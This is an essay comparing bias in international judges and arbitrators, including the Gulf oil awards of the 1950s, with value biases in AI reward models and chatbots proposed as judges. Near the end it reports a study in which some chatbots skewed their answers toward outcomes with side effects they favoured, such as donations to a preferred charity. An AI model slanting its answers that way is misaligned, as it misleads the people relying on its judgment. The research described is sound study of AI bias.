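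Posner and de Figueiredo (2004), in *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?*, examined the 56 cases since 1946 in which the judges had voted on a question of substance. They tested whether votes varied with things that ought to be irrelevant, such as the judge's nationality, because the right legal answer is rarely obvious enough to check votes against. The judges in their counts can be divided into three groups. The applicant is the state that brings the case.

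| Who the judge is | Votes | For the applicant | For the respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the applicant, or its ad hoc judge | 81 | 72 (89%) | 9 (11%) |
| From the respondent, or its ad hoc judge | 79 | 8 (10%) | 71 (90%) |
| Tied to neither | 1,277 | 648 (51%) | 629 (49%) |

The first two rows are strong evidence about insiders, whose votes largely cancel because each side usually has one. Only the third row tests the outside judge. Its even split doesn't show that each of these judges was neutral, because the result would be the same if half of them leaned heavily towards applicants and the other half towards respondents. Whether a judge leaned depends on who the parties were.

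Posner and de Figueiredo therefore sorted states into blocs, including the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. When a non-member brought a claim against a member, judges from OECD countries voted for the applicant 25% of the time. Judges who shared membership with neither side did so 54% of the time. These figures appear to include votes by the parties' own judges, since the counts add up to the full 1,437 votes, but that flaw can explain at most part of the gap. Even if all 71 votes that respondents' judges cast for their own states were in the first group of 171, the other 100 would have supported the applicant only about 43% of the time.

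Rich respondents may also have had better cases. To account for this, Posner and de Figueiredo compared judges who sat in the same case, so the strength of the claim was the same for all of them. They also allowed for each judge's general tendency to vote for applicants. Judges still favoured the state whose income per head was closer to their own country's. They also favoured states with political systems similar to their own country's, but this effect fell to zero when the same equation included wealth. Judges from the applicant's own region were, if anything, slightly less likely to vote for it. The 2004 draft estimated that judges with no home state in the case voted for the more similar side about 70 to 80% of the time.

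In the published version of *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) reported strong evidence that judges favour their own states and states of similar wealth. They found weaker evidence that judges favour states with similar political systems, and weaker still for states with similar cultures, which they measured by language and religion. They found weak or no evidence of bias along regional and military alignments. Of these factors, culture is the closest to a value tradition, so the finding most relevant to a judge who shares neither party's values is also among the least certain. There are signs of cultural bias in the cases the court decided from 2005 to 2016, in which judges favoured their home states and also states that shared their home country's majority language.

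The estimates rest on less information than the number of votes suggests. The 1,437 votes come from only 56 cases, and the fifteen or so judges in each case deliberate together before voting, so their votes are far from independent. Income figures were available for only about half of the votes. The draft also tentatively predicted that Yugoslavia's claim against France over NATO's bombing in 1999 would end in an 8–8 tie, which the court's Chinese president would break in France's favour. In December 2004 the court ruled unanimously that it had no jurisdiction, though its judges disagreed about the reasons. One wrong forecast does not refute a statistical model, but it is a reminder that the law can produce a result that one would not predict from the judges' home countries.

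A larger and more recent study, Dyevre's *Decision Making on the World Court* (2025), is consistent with the bloc findings. Dyevre analysed the court's divided votes up to January 2023 with item response modelling, which places judges who often vote together close to one another on a line. Dyevre then compared the judges' positions with those that earlier researchers had estimated for countries from votes in the UN General Assembly. The main division on the court was the same as in the Assembly, between states more and less aligned with the West. Judges from more pro-Western states were less likely to favour anti-Western litigants.

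This fits the map in the previous section, where a judge far from both parties could still lean towards one of them. However, Dyevre's method cannot use unanimous decisions to tell judges apart, so its scale describes how judges divide when they disagree, not how often politics decides a case.

Judges at this court are also less detached than an ideal outsider. Posner and de Figueiredo observe that most had spent their careers in government service and depended on governments for reappointment or their next post. A judge from a third state may favour a similar party because they share values, or because the judge's government wants that party to win. Researchers cannot tell from votes alone which explanation is correct, and only shared values could explain favouritism by an outsider whom no government sponsors.

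By contrast, Erik Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), which analysed dissents at the European Court of Human Rights, found no evidence that judges systematically applied cultural or geopolitical biases. It did find some evidence that judges with insecure careers favoured their own governments. Judges differed most clearly over how far the court should defer to states in general. Those from formerly socialist countries were more likely to find violations by their own governments and by other formerly socialist ones, so similarity sometimes made a judge stricter. The states before the court all belong to one regional organisation and have accepted one treaty, so judges and parties there probably differ less than, say, Japan and Nicaragua do.

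The effect of such leanings depends on the make-up of the bench. In a simple model of disputes between a rich and a poor state, each side is equally often in the right, and every judge votes independently, with a 75% chance of favouring the state closer in wealth to the judge's own. A single judge from a rich country would then find for the rich state 75% of the time, and three such judges, deciding by majority, would do so 84% of the time. With seven judges from rich countries and six from poor ones, the figure would be about 57%. Real judges influence one another, so the exact figures do not carry over, but a tribunal of outsiders who resemble one another can still favour one side more often than any of its members would alone.

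### Arbitrators between investors and states

Studies of investor-state cases disagree on whether arbitrators lean as strongly as judges at the International Court of Justice appear to. If they do, the appointment figures would be worrying. In *Does an Arbitrator's Background Influence the Outcome of an Investor-State Arbitration?*, Polanco Lazo and Desilvestro (2018) collected data on 541 arbitrators and 817 cases, of which 528 had ended. They compared outcomes with the arbitrators' experience, nationality, language, age, gender, legal training and professional background. With some exceptions, they found that these characteristics had no decisive influence.

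The earlier studies they review are more divided. Susan Franck reported in 2009 that the development status of the presiding arbitrator's country had no significant overall relationship with outcomes, though in some situations tribunals ordered developed states to pay less when the president came from a developing country. In 180 decided ICSID cases, Anton Strezhnev (2016) found that investors' chances of winning were about 25% higher when the presiding arbitrator came from an advanced economy and had worked in government than when the presiding arbitrator had worked purely in private practice or academia. Michael Waibel and Yanhui Wu (2017) studied 500 ICSID arbitrators and found that decisions correlated strongly with the arbitrators' policy preferences but only weakly with an outside measure of legal strength. Of the possible sources of bias, coming from a developing country stood out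 most.

An arbitrator's professional history may matter as much as their origin. Julian Donaubauer and colleagues (2017) used a database with 471 decided cases. They counted how often each arbitrator had previously represented investors and subtracted how often they had represented states. Investors were more likely to win when this difference was higher. A disclosure form might reveal an arbitrator's past clients, which a nationality rule would miss.

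Most of these studies compare arbitrators with other arbitrators, so they cannot detect a lean that all of them share. If arbitrators from Paris and Nairobi all trusted written contracts a little too much, a study of nationality would find no effect. Malcolm Langford, Daniel Behn and Maksim Usynin divided investor-state arbitrators into Western and non-Western and studied decisions up to August 2018. According to Greineder and Simonova, the three researchers supported a wider pool of arbitrators as a matter of policy but questioned whether it would materially change results. If it would not, the reason might be that Western arbitrators are even-handed, or equally that non-Western arbitrators reach the top of the profession by absorbing its values.

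Testing whether arbitrators lean the same way requires a standard from outside the profession. Gus Van Harten's 2012 study came closer to this by examining how tribunals resolved disputed questions about their own jurisdiction in 140 awards. Only investors can bring these claims, so arbitrators as a group have a financial reason to read their jurisdiction broadly. Polanco Lazo and Desilvestro report that he found tentative support for systemic bias. But someone who thinks investment treaties should be read broadly would consider the same awards correct.

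### Which disputes reach a judge, and why judges vote alike

The cases in these studies are not a random sample of disputes. Posner and de Figueiredo suggest that states may settle the legally easy ones, leaving the court with those where the law is unclear. Judges might then follow politics only when the law gives them little guidance, and the figures would exaggerate their bias across disputes in general. The figures would still be informative about hard cases, where parties most need a judge.

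The selection of cases can also hide bias. A state that expects a hostile bench can stay away, and by 2004 only about a third of all states had ever appeared before the court. If everyone knew that a tribunal favoured investors, states would settle the cases they now narrowly lose, and investors would bring weaker claims. The investors' success rate might end up near half, as it would before an even-handed tribunal. Overall win rates are therefore weak evidence for or against bias, and comparing judges within the same case is more useful.

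A more fundamental reply is that judges may vote alike because they sincerely hold the same view of the law. A judge from a rich country may have learned at law school that a state must pay full market value when it nationalises a foreign company, while a judge from a poorer one may have learned that the state's circumstances can reduce the sum. Each would tend to favour states like their own without considering who the parties were. Allowing for a judge's general tendency to support applicants does not remove this effect, because the same view of the law helps applicants in some cases and respondents in others. Brekoulakis makes a related criticism of voting studies in arbitration, arguing that they infer arbitrators' policy preferences or financial incentives too simplistically from patterns of outcomes.

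The reply is a good defence of the judges' honesty but a weaker one of their neutrality, because a party from another tradition has reason to fear the convictions a judge sincerely holds from their own tradition, which will recur in every similar case. Such a conviction is also an error if the law does not really require what the judge believes it does. Counting votes cannot settle that question, but reading the written reasons sometimes can, as in the Abu Dhabi oil award of 1951, where the English arbitrator explained why he would not apply the local law.

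## What happened when outside arbitrators judged the Gulf oil disputes?

### The sheikh and the seabed

On 11 January 1939 Sheikh Shakhbut, the ruler of Abu Dhabi, gave a British company, Petroleum Development (Trucial Coast), the sole right to look for oil in his territory for 75 years. Britain controlled his foreign relations and would approve concessions only for British-controlled companies. The contract covered his lands, islands and territorial waters. Nobody thought about the seabed further out, because the legal doctrine giving coastal states rights there did not yet exist.

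That changed in 1945, when US President Harry Truman claimed the continental shelf, the seabed beyond territorial waters. Gulf rulers made similar claims in 1949. The company argued that its concession automatically extended to Abu Dhabi's share, but in December 1950 Shakhbut granted that share to an American firm, Superior Oil. According to the Arabian Gulf Digital Archive's *historical summary of events in the Persian Gulf Sheikhdoms* (1953), a British official record, Superior paid 1,000,000 rupees at once and promised the same every year. The British company's annual payment had started at 100,000 rupees.

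Under the 1939 contract, each side chose an arbitrator, and a referee decided if the two disagreed. In practice, the two arbitrators acted as advocates and the referee decided alone. The company wanted a specialist in international law as referee, but the sheikh's lawyers refused anyone who was not British, saying that the sheikh dealt with no other country. Lord Asquith, a judge of Britain's highest court, became the referee. The nationality rules that arbitral institutions now use would have allowed the sheikh to object to Asquith because he shared the company's nationality.

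### How Asquith chose the law

Asquith heard the case in Paris in August 1951. He reasoned that a contract made and performed in Abu Dhabi would normally come under Abu Dhabi's law, but that "no such law can reasonably be said to exist". He wrote that the sheikh administered "a purely discretionary justice with the assistance of the Koran". He thought it fanciful to expect "this very primitive region" to have a settled body of legal principles for interpreting modern commercial contracts.

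He held that English law did not apply as such either. Instead he relied on a clause in which both parties promised to interpret the agreement consistently with reason. He took this to mean "the good sense and common practice of the generality of civilised nations", or a "modern law of nature". He thought some English rules were so firmly grounded in reason that they were part of this law.

So an English judge was deciding which English rules were universal. He kept the rule that the words of a written contract come first, and the maxim that listing some things implies excluding others. He dropped the rule against using earlier negotiations as evidence. He also dropped the rule that an ambiguous grant by the Crown should be read in the Crown's favour, because he considered it a relic of English feudalism. That rule would have helped the sheikh. He may have been right about each rule, but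 he did not check them against other legal systems.

Two professors of Arabic had largely agreed on a translation of the concession, which covered the ruler's lands "and all the islands and sea waters which belong to that area". Asquith read these words as a reasonable person would have in 1939. He took "sea waters" to mean territorial waters and, since "oil is not won from salt water", held that the company also had rights to the ground beneath them. The sheikh, who had denied this, lost on that point but won on the continental shelf, because nobody in 1939 could have meant to grant rights under a doctrine that nobody had heard of. Superior gave up its concession in 1952, and the following year the sheikh sold the rights again, to an associate of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company.

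### Bias in the outcome and bias in the standard

Asquith dismissed the ruler's law, but the ruler won the main point of the case, so the result alone shows no sign of prejudice against him. A judge is biased in outcome if one side tends to get more than it is due under the proper standard, and biased in the choice of standard if one side's standard, or something close to it, tends to displace the other's, whoever wins.

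In a hypothetical set of 100 disputes between rulers and companies, an arbitrator always applies a foreign standard instead of the local one. The two standards give the same result in 80 disputes, with each side winning 40, and opposite results in the other 20. If the foreign standard favors the company in ten of those 20 and the ruler in ten, each side wins 50 disputes overall, as it would under the local standard. The totals look fair, but 20 losers would have won under the local standard. If the foreign standard favors the company in all 20, companies win 60 disputes instead of 40.

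An arbitrator's choice of standard can also influence lawyers long after the dispute is settled. They still quote the reasons Asquith gave for his award. In February 1950 another British judge, Lord Radcliffe, had heard a very similar dispute between Qatar and a sister company. He sat in Doha, according to a record in the Qatar Digital Library, and ruled largely for Qatar. He gave no reasons, and few people remember his award.

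Asquith's picture of Abu Dhabi, however, drew on what the sheikh's own lawyers had told him. They had called the sheikh's people "primitive in the extreme" and said that he ruled by the Koran and his own judgment, with no other written law. They wanted to show that such a man could not have intended to grant anything as technical as a continental shelf, and they warned Asquith against applying English principles to him. But when Asquith asked about Abu Dhabi's law, their leading barrister replied that it would apply if there were any.

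The sheikh had let Superior Oil choose that barrister, and the company needed the sheikh to win. People in Abu Dhabi did settle disputes by unwritten custom and compromise, but nobody at the hearing explained how that custom might apply to a contract. Since both sides had conceded the point, Asquith's choice of law is easier to defend than his language. The episode also shows that an outside judge may never hear a party's own standard if outsiders present that party's case.

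### Qatar, 1953

In the next Qatar case, the ruler did plead his own law. The International Marine Oil Company had agreed to pay 1,000,000 rupees on each anniversary of 5 August 1949 for the right to look for oil offshore. It found no oil in commercial quantities and ended the agreement on 3 August 1952, two days before the next payment was due. The ruler had a claim to nearly all of that payment if it was rent for the year just ending, but to none of it if it was rent for the coming year.

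Quimbee's case summary *Ruler of Qatar v. International Marine Oil Co. Ltd* records that the ruler argued for Islamic law, as the law of Qatar, and the company objected. The referee, another English judge named Sir Alfred Bucknill, thought the location of the oil, the ruler's part in the contract and its Arabic text all pointed to Islamic law. But after hearing two experts, he rejected it for two reasons. He concluded, in almost the same words as Asquith, that Qatar had no settled body of principles for interpreting modern commercial contracts. Both experts also thought Islamic law might invalidate parts of the agreement. Bucknill therefore applied "justice, equity and good conscience".

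His second reason is better. People who sign a contract usually want it to be valid, so they are unlikely to have intended it to be governed by a law that would cancel it. But this reasoning will always count against whichever tradition forbids more. The first reason is weak on the facts of the case. Both experts had told Bucknill that Islamic law allowed a yearly payment to be divided according to time, so on that legal issue, at least, his choice of standard seems to have made no difference. *Banishing the Ghost of Lord Asquith's Award*, an article on arbitration in the Middle East, counts the award among those that went against Gulf rulers.

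### Aramco, 1958

In the Saudi case, the parties wrote Islamic law into their arbitration agreement. In 1933 the government had granted an American company, later called Aramco, the exclusive right to "transport, deal with, carry away and export" the oil it found. In January 1954 the government gave a tanker company owned by the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis priority in shipping Saudi oil by sea for thirty years. Aramco said this broke its contract.

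The tribunal consisted of Habachy, Hassan and the referee, Sauser-Hall. Hassan had replaced Badawi, who had died. The parties told the arbitrators to apply Saudi law, meaning the Hanbali school of Islamic law, to matters within Saudi jurisdiction. For matters beyond it, they could apply whatever law they thought appropriate.

The arbitrators in the dispute between Saudi Arabia and Aramco accepted that the concession drew its legal force from Saudi law. But Saudi law had no specific rules on oil production before 1933, so they treated the contract itself as filling the gap. For sea transport and some other matters, they turned to public international law. They also held that interpretation of the contract "should not be based" on Hanbali law alone, because interpretation was an art governed by logic and common sense (Trans-Lex, *ARAMCO-Award*, 1963). They found for Aramco, holding that its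 right to transport and export oil included shipping it overseas, so the government could not give Onassis priority in shipping it.

Hanbali law might have led to the same result. The government itself had accepted that Muslim principles of interpretation match those of other legal systems. It had also pointed out that Hanbali jurists read general terms broadly unless something limits them. That rule seems to help Aramco, because its contract mentioned transport without excluding the sea. Aramco also submitted opinions from scholars who thought Hanbali law let it dispose of its oil as it wished. The government's defeat therefore doesn't prove that the outcome was biased, just as the sheikh's victory didn't prove that the standard was neutral.

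One of the tribunal's rules, however, suggests a bias against the state. The arbitrators held that a state could rely on a restriction to a broadly worded concession only if the restriction was clear and unequivocal. Asquith had refused to apply the English rule that favours the Crown when a grant is ambiguous. In both cases the arbitrators denied the ruler the benefit of the doubt, but two cases are too few to establish a systematic bias.

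### Whom the awards served

Critics see the awards as part of a wider pattern of setting local law aside. *The Sheikh of Abu Dhabi Arbitration 1951* (2023), a chapter in a history of investment law, argues that taking oil contracts out of local law shielded companies from states' claims over their own resources and preserved imperial domination for the benefit of Western states and companies. Baamir and Bantekas (2009), in *Saudi Law as Lex Arbitri*, object that arbitrators dismissed Islamic law as too undeveloped for business disputes, or as unable to protect private parties, even though the parties had agreed to it. The parties in the Aramco case had made such an agreement, but the Abu Dhabi contract had no clause choosing a national or religious law.

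Critics can also point to how the Abu Dhabi concession was negotiated. In 1938 the senior British official in the Gulf was so frustrated with Sheikh Shakhbut that he considered seizing his pearling fleet or bombarding his fort. He apparently never told the sheikh this, and Shakhbut had his own reasons to sign, including relatives who wanted their share of the bonuses. Still, the two sides did not bargain as equals, and an arbitrator who puts the written text first will usually favour whichever side had more power when they wrote it.

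Defenders reply that the tribunals could find no local rule for the questions they faced. Abu Dhabi had perhaps 10,000 people, most of whom could not read, and its only court was a Sharia court. Ballantyne's *Arab Commercial Laws* describes a "legal vacuum" in Kuwait after its oil exports took off, which Kuwait and later its neighbours filled with imported laws. Western companies also wanted different things, since the sheikh's victory over the British company was also a victory for Superior Oil.

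This defence explains why the arbitrators had to extend some body of law to new facts, but not why that law had to be close to their own. English law had no rule about the continental shelf in 1939 either, but Asquith did not conclude that English law was missing. Baamir and Bantekas describe the Hanbali school as strict about religious ritual but the most flexible of the Islamic schools in commerce. The arbitrators might have got further by asking a Hanbali jurist how to extend the school's principles than by looking for an existing rule on oil.

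### Did the awards turn the Gulf against arbitration?

*Banishing the Ghost of Lord Asquith's Award* blames the three awards for decades of harm to arbitration in the Middle East. But after Asquith's award, Kuwait, Dubai, Sharjah and several other Gulf states still signed oil concessions with arbitration clauses, and many of these contracts were governed by something like general principles of law. For decades, most legal scholars cited Asquith neutrally or with approval. Severe criticism became common only after 2000, when Amr Shalakany, in the *Harvard International Law Journal*, treated the award as an origin of bias against poorer countries.

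The best evidence of a direct reaction is from Saudi Arabia. On 25 June 1963 its Council of Ministers adopted Resolution 58, which barred government bodies from accepting arbitration in disputes with companies and individuals they had contracts with. Baamir and Bantekas call the resolution a result of the Aramco award. *Ousting choice of law in international contracts*, an article on the case, also links the government's defeat to its refusal to arbitrate.

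The link between the Aramco award and the resolution is plausible, because the Saudi government had been involved in very few arbitrations and had lost this one. But the resolution came five years after the award, and the passage of it quoted in Amir's *Arbitrating with Saudi Governmental Bodies* (2020) does not mention Aramco. Baamir and Bantekas support their claim by citing the resolution and recounting the dispute, but they give no statement of the ministers' reasons. According to Mondaq's *Who's Winning And Who's Whining Under Saudi Arabia's New Enforcement Law*, the government accepted the award and renegotiated the concession.

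Saudi Arabia was also more widely reluctant to rely on arbitration. Before 1983, Baamir and Bantekas report, Saudi courts did not recognise arbitration agreements even between private parties, and no one enforced an award if the loser ignored it. The Aramco award probably contributed to Resolution 58, but the available evidence does not show that the ministers would have allowed government arbitration without it. The evidence that the Abu Dhabi and Qatar awards contributed is weaker still, since Saudi Arabia was not a party to either.

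### Arbitration on Gulf terms

Saudi Arabia reopened arbitration gradually and kept control of it. Its 1983 arbitration law, which Baamir and Bantekas describe as a codification of Hanbali principles, gave private businesses a workable system, but Saudi authorities supervised it and had to approve each arbitration agreement. Government bodies still needed permission from the President of the Council of Ministers to arbitrate, under Article 3 of WIPO's *The Law of Arbitration*. A court refused to enforce an award against King Abdul-Aziz University because the university had agreed to arbitrate in breach of Resolution 58.

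A 2012 law kept the requirement for permission but allowed exceptions where another law provided for them. The requirement is now in Article 10 of the Saudi Ministry of Investment's *Law of Arbitration* (2025). The larger change for government bodies came in 2019. Amir explains that a new procurement law let them arbitrate with the finance minister's approval, normally in contracts worth more than 100 million riyals. They may accept the rules of a foreign arbitration centre only when the other party is foreign. A separate order required government bodies and state-owned companies to hold arbitrations with foreign investors inside the kingdom, at the Saudi Center for Commercial Arbitration (founded in 2014) or another licensed centre.

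*Banishing the Ghost of Lord Asquith's Award* reports that other Gulf states have also opened arbitration centres and passed laws that support arbitration, and that Arab parties now bring more claims themselves. In 2025 the Saudi Council of Ministers, which had imposed the ban in 1963, resolved to develop arbitration further, according to Mayer Brown's *Saudi Council Of Ministers Resolves To Further Grow Arbitration In The KSA* (2025). Under the 2019 procurement rules, Saudi law must govern the substance of any dispute that a government body sends to arbitration, so the arbitrators no longer choose the standard they apply.

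## Where does an AI judge get its values?

Lord Asquith's idea of reason came from a career in English law, and the parties could have guessed that before they appointed him. An AI judge also gets its standards from training, but many people shape that training, and none of them has the parties' dispute in mind. They include the people who wrote the text the model learns from, the developers who select that text, and the people who rate the model's answers.

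### How a reward model scores an answer

Developers usually start with a base model, which is a language model pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Human raters then read pairs of answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to adjust the base model into a reward model, which gives each answer a single number, *r*, that tends to be higher for answers people like.

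A standard formula, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out, connects the scores to the raters' choices. The probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

Suppose the borrower in the riba dispute asks an AI adviser whether to pay the $1,500 charge. Answer 1 is that he should pay because he signed the contract, and answer 2 is that he should refuse because the charge is riba. If the reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives about an 82% probability that a rater will prefer answer 1. The formula uses only the difference, so scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same result.

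The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. Here the penalty is 0.20 if the rater picked answer 1 and 1.70 if the rater picked answer 2. Training changes the scores to reduce the total penalty, so an unexpected choice moves them more than an expected one.

Some AI judges are reward models. Others are chatbots asked for a verdict. Developers commonly use reward models to train chatbots, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The raters' preferences can therefore influence the verdicts of both kinds of judge.

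### Pooling raters who disagree

Suppose that 70 of 100 raters come from a commercial tradition and choose answer 1, while 30 object to charging interest and choose answer 2. The reward model has no information about who the raters are, so it fits the score difference that predicts a 70% preference for answer 1, which is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Each rater is sure of their choice, but the formula treats their disagreement as noise around a single mild preference that they all share.

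Training a chatbot on these scores can increase the majority's advantage. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the odds of answer 1 over answer 2 by exp(*β* × 0.85), where *β* is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. A chatbot that started at even odds would have a 70% chance of giving answer 1 if *β* is 1, and about a 99% chance if *β* is 5. Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training, which removes the 30 objectors from the data.

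With more than two answers, the larger group does not always get its first choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose a third answer is that the borrower pays the $1,500 to charity. Of 100 new raters, 55 rank paying the lender first, charity second and refusal last. The other 45 rank charity first, refusal second and paying the lender last. Charity ranks first with a score of 72.5%, ahead of paying the lender at 55%, although most raters prefer paying the lender.

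| Answer | Preferred to paying the lender | Preferred to paying charity | Preferred to refusing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the lender | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Pay charity | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Refuse to pay | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Charity wins, although most raters would rather the lender got the money than the charity. This resembles the compromise in the Saudi central bank's rule, and many people would think it a good result. But the result depends on which answers the developer showed the raters. If refusing were not an option, paying the lender would win by 55 to 45.

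The count also leaves out how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. As a result, some poorer students never find out how they could afford college, in exchange for a little convenience for the majority.

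One remedy is to train more than one reward model. *PAFO* (2026) assumes that a reward model trained on mixed data leans towards the majority's preferences, and trains it further on a minority's ratings to produce a version specialised for that minority. That could help a chatbot that serves one user at a time. In a dispute between a member of the majority and a member of the minority, somebody would still have to decide which version judges it.

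### What the base model contributes

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that two reward models can learn from the same ratings and still have considerably different values. Raters are therefore not the only source of a reward model's values. The study tested ten high-ranking open-weight reward models (ones whose files anyone can download). Six were based on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2.

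The researchers used 54 versions of a simple question, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. Each reward model scored a list of words as possible answers. The words came from a psychological dictionary that separates "agency", which concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), from "communion", which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). The researchers then compared how highly each model ranked the two kinds of word.

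Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, so the models were not simply scoring certain words highly regardless of the question. The differences were about 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues call a medium effect. Llama-based models leaned toward agency only in comparison with Gemma-based models. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while those for a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words.

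The base models showed the same division before any preference training, in the probabilities they gave to these words. The researchers also compared 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chatbots of different sizes. In every pairing, Llama was relatively more inclined towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

To see whether more ratings would remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and levelled off about a third of the way through, without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that was not enough for reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion more strongly than Gemma.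 Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that developer used a training method designed to preserve more of the base model.

The study tested one-word answers, which are very different from verdicts, and did not test disputes. Still, such a lean could matter when a family claims an ancestral field and a company claims the freedom to buy it. A developer who picks a base model because it is cheap or fast also picks its lean, probably without knowing what it is. The choice can affect a chatbot in two ways, because the base model shapes the reward model's scores and supplies the starting probabilities that training multiplies.

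### Whose opinions score well

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open-source reward models with survey respondents. Most of the data came from the third quarter of 2024, so the models are old. Elle had each model score every possible reply to survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how closely these matched the replies of different social groups. In a survey of people from many countries, the models' match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match.

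Although the models differed in how well they matched people overall, they tended to match the same groups best, namely people from the American South and people with less formal education. On American opinion surveys covering 60 groups, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This pattern is consistent with systematic bias, which consulting several of these models would not cancel.

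Some research finds that AI judges lean secular and liberal. In *EValueSteer*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two reward models and four chatbots acting as judges. Each model chose between pairs of written answers that expressed opposite values. Without any information about the user, the models generally favoured answers that gave less importance to God, national pride and respect for authority.

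The two studies used different models and questions, and their methods may explain part of the conflict. A reward model that gives similar scores to every reply on a survey will appear to match any group whose members are divided. Some of the agreement Elle measured could therefore come from the model's lack of clear preferences. Ghate and colleagues forced a choice between two answers, which is closer to what a judge does.

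In the widest audit, *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) grouped more than 1,500 people around the world by nine attributes: age, gender, employment, education, marital status, English proficiency, religion, ethnicity and location. They measured how often each of nine reward models gave its highest score to the answer the person preferred. For each model and attribute, they then found the largest gap in this rate between any two groups. Depending on the model, the gap was 7.8 to 16.1 percentage points for religion and 0.8 to 5.6 points for gender.

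The size of these gaps is partly due to the method, because religion has more categories than gender, some of them small, so the highest and lowest would be further apart even by chance. But for eight of the nine models, chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences between religious groups. Li and colleagues name religion, ethnicity and location as the most critical attributes, and all three are closely related to value traditions.

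In another test, they had chatbots such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and then scored the answers. Non-religious answers averaged −6.33, Christian ones −6.94, Muslim ones −7.08 and Buddhist ones −7.23. If these scores follow the formula above, a non-religious answer would have a 68% chance of beating a Muslim one when their scores differ by as much as these averages do. However, chatbots wrote all the answers, and a clumsy imitation of a Muslim's answer might deserve a low score. The test is therefore better evidence of how these systems judge each other's imitations of Muslims than of how they would judge a real litigant.

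### A judge with no passport and no stake

An AI judge has measurable preferences about religion, authority and freedom that nobody chose for the dispute. It would still satisfy every nationality rule in international arbitration, since it has no citizenship, and it has no relatives, former clients or prospect of reappointment. Its developer may also replace the base model during a long contract, and the parties would then have a judge with the same name but different preferences.

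An AI model's answers can favour one result even when the model gains nothing from it. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether a model's answers change when a bet gives the outcome a side effect, such as a donation. Google's Gemini gave biased answers in all five rewordings of the test, and Anthropic's Claude models did so in all but one. When the bet was between two charities, the Claude models' answers favoured Doctors Without Borders over Greenpeace.

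### Can people correct the lean?

Defenders of AI judges can reply that a model's preferences are far easier to measure and correct than a person's. The claim about measurement is the stronger of the two. Researchers can give a model the same case thousands of times, swap the parties' religions and see whether the verdict changes. This test would not work as well on a human arbitrator, who would remember the first hearing.

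However, the results can depend heavily on how researchers ask. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that, on the same set of moral questions, five reward models scored between 0.42 and 0.59 with one template and between 0.69 and 0.79 with another. An auditor who used only one wording could easily misjudge a model.

Correction has had more mixed results, and the simplest method works worst. Elle tested three ways of moving reward models towards 180 different groups by adding a sentence to the prompt, for example telling the model to answer as if it were female. The effects were detectable but very small, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the target group better without the added sentence. Telling this kind of judge that the borrower is a Muslim would probably have little effect.

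Ghate and colleagues gave their models much more information. They built 288 imaginary users from answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, and added preferences about writing style. The models had to choose the answer each user would prefer. The best model's accuracy rose from 42% with no information about the user to about 75% with the full profile, which contained around 200 statements about the user's values. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%.

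The 99% figure is inflated because the researchers kept only questions that a strong model answered perfectly when given the relevant facts. The gap between the two results still shows that these models could follow a value once someone pointed it out, but often failed to find it in a long description. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that standard reward models judge less well when they receive a user's raw history. In a real dispute, lawyers or AI agents would pick out the relevant facts for the judge, so a hearing might resemble the easier condition. Who picked the facts would then matter, as it did when Superior Oil's barrister told Asquith about Abu Dhabi's law.

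Some tests also gave the models a user whose values favoured one answer and whose taste in writing favoured the other, without saying which mattered more. The models followed style more often than values, by about 33 percentage points on average. Most models also preferred longer answers when they knew nothing about the user. Even a judge that leans neither way on interest could therefore favour the party with the longer brief, much as a preference for written records could decide the dispute over the field.

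Developers can also retrain the model. Li and colleagues adjusted two reward models to give more equal scores to answers from different groups. The average gap in agreement fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points in one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the other, but the models lost about 8% of their general ability to score answers. They became worse at scoring reasoning, which matters for a judge. Equal scores are also inappropriate when only one party's answer is correct.

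The most promising method changes how a judge's observations are weighted without changing the model itself. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 AI judges to choose between answers and also to compare them on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 86% of the time on which answer had more of an attribute. Agreement was much lower on some important attributes, including factual accuracy (64%), but much of the disagreement over winners came from how each judge weighted what it observed. One of Google's models, for instance, put more weight on empathy than on correctness.

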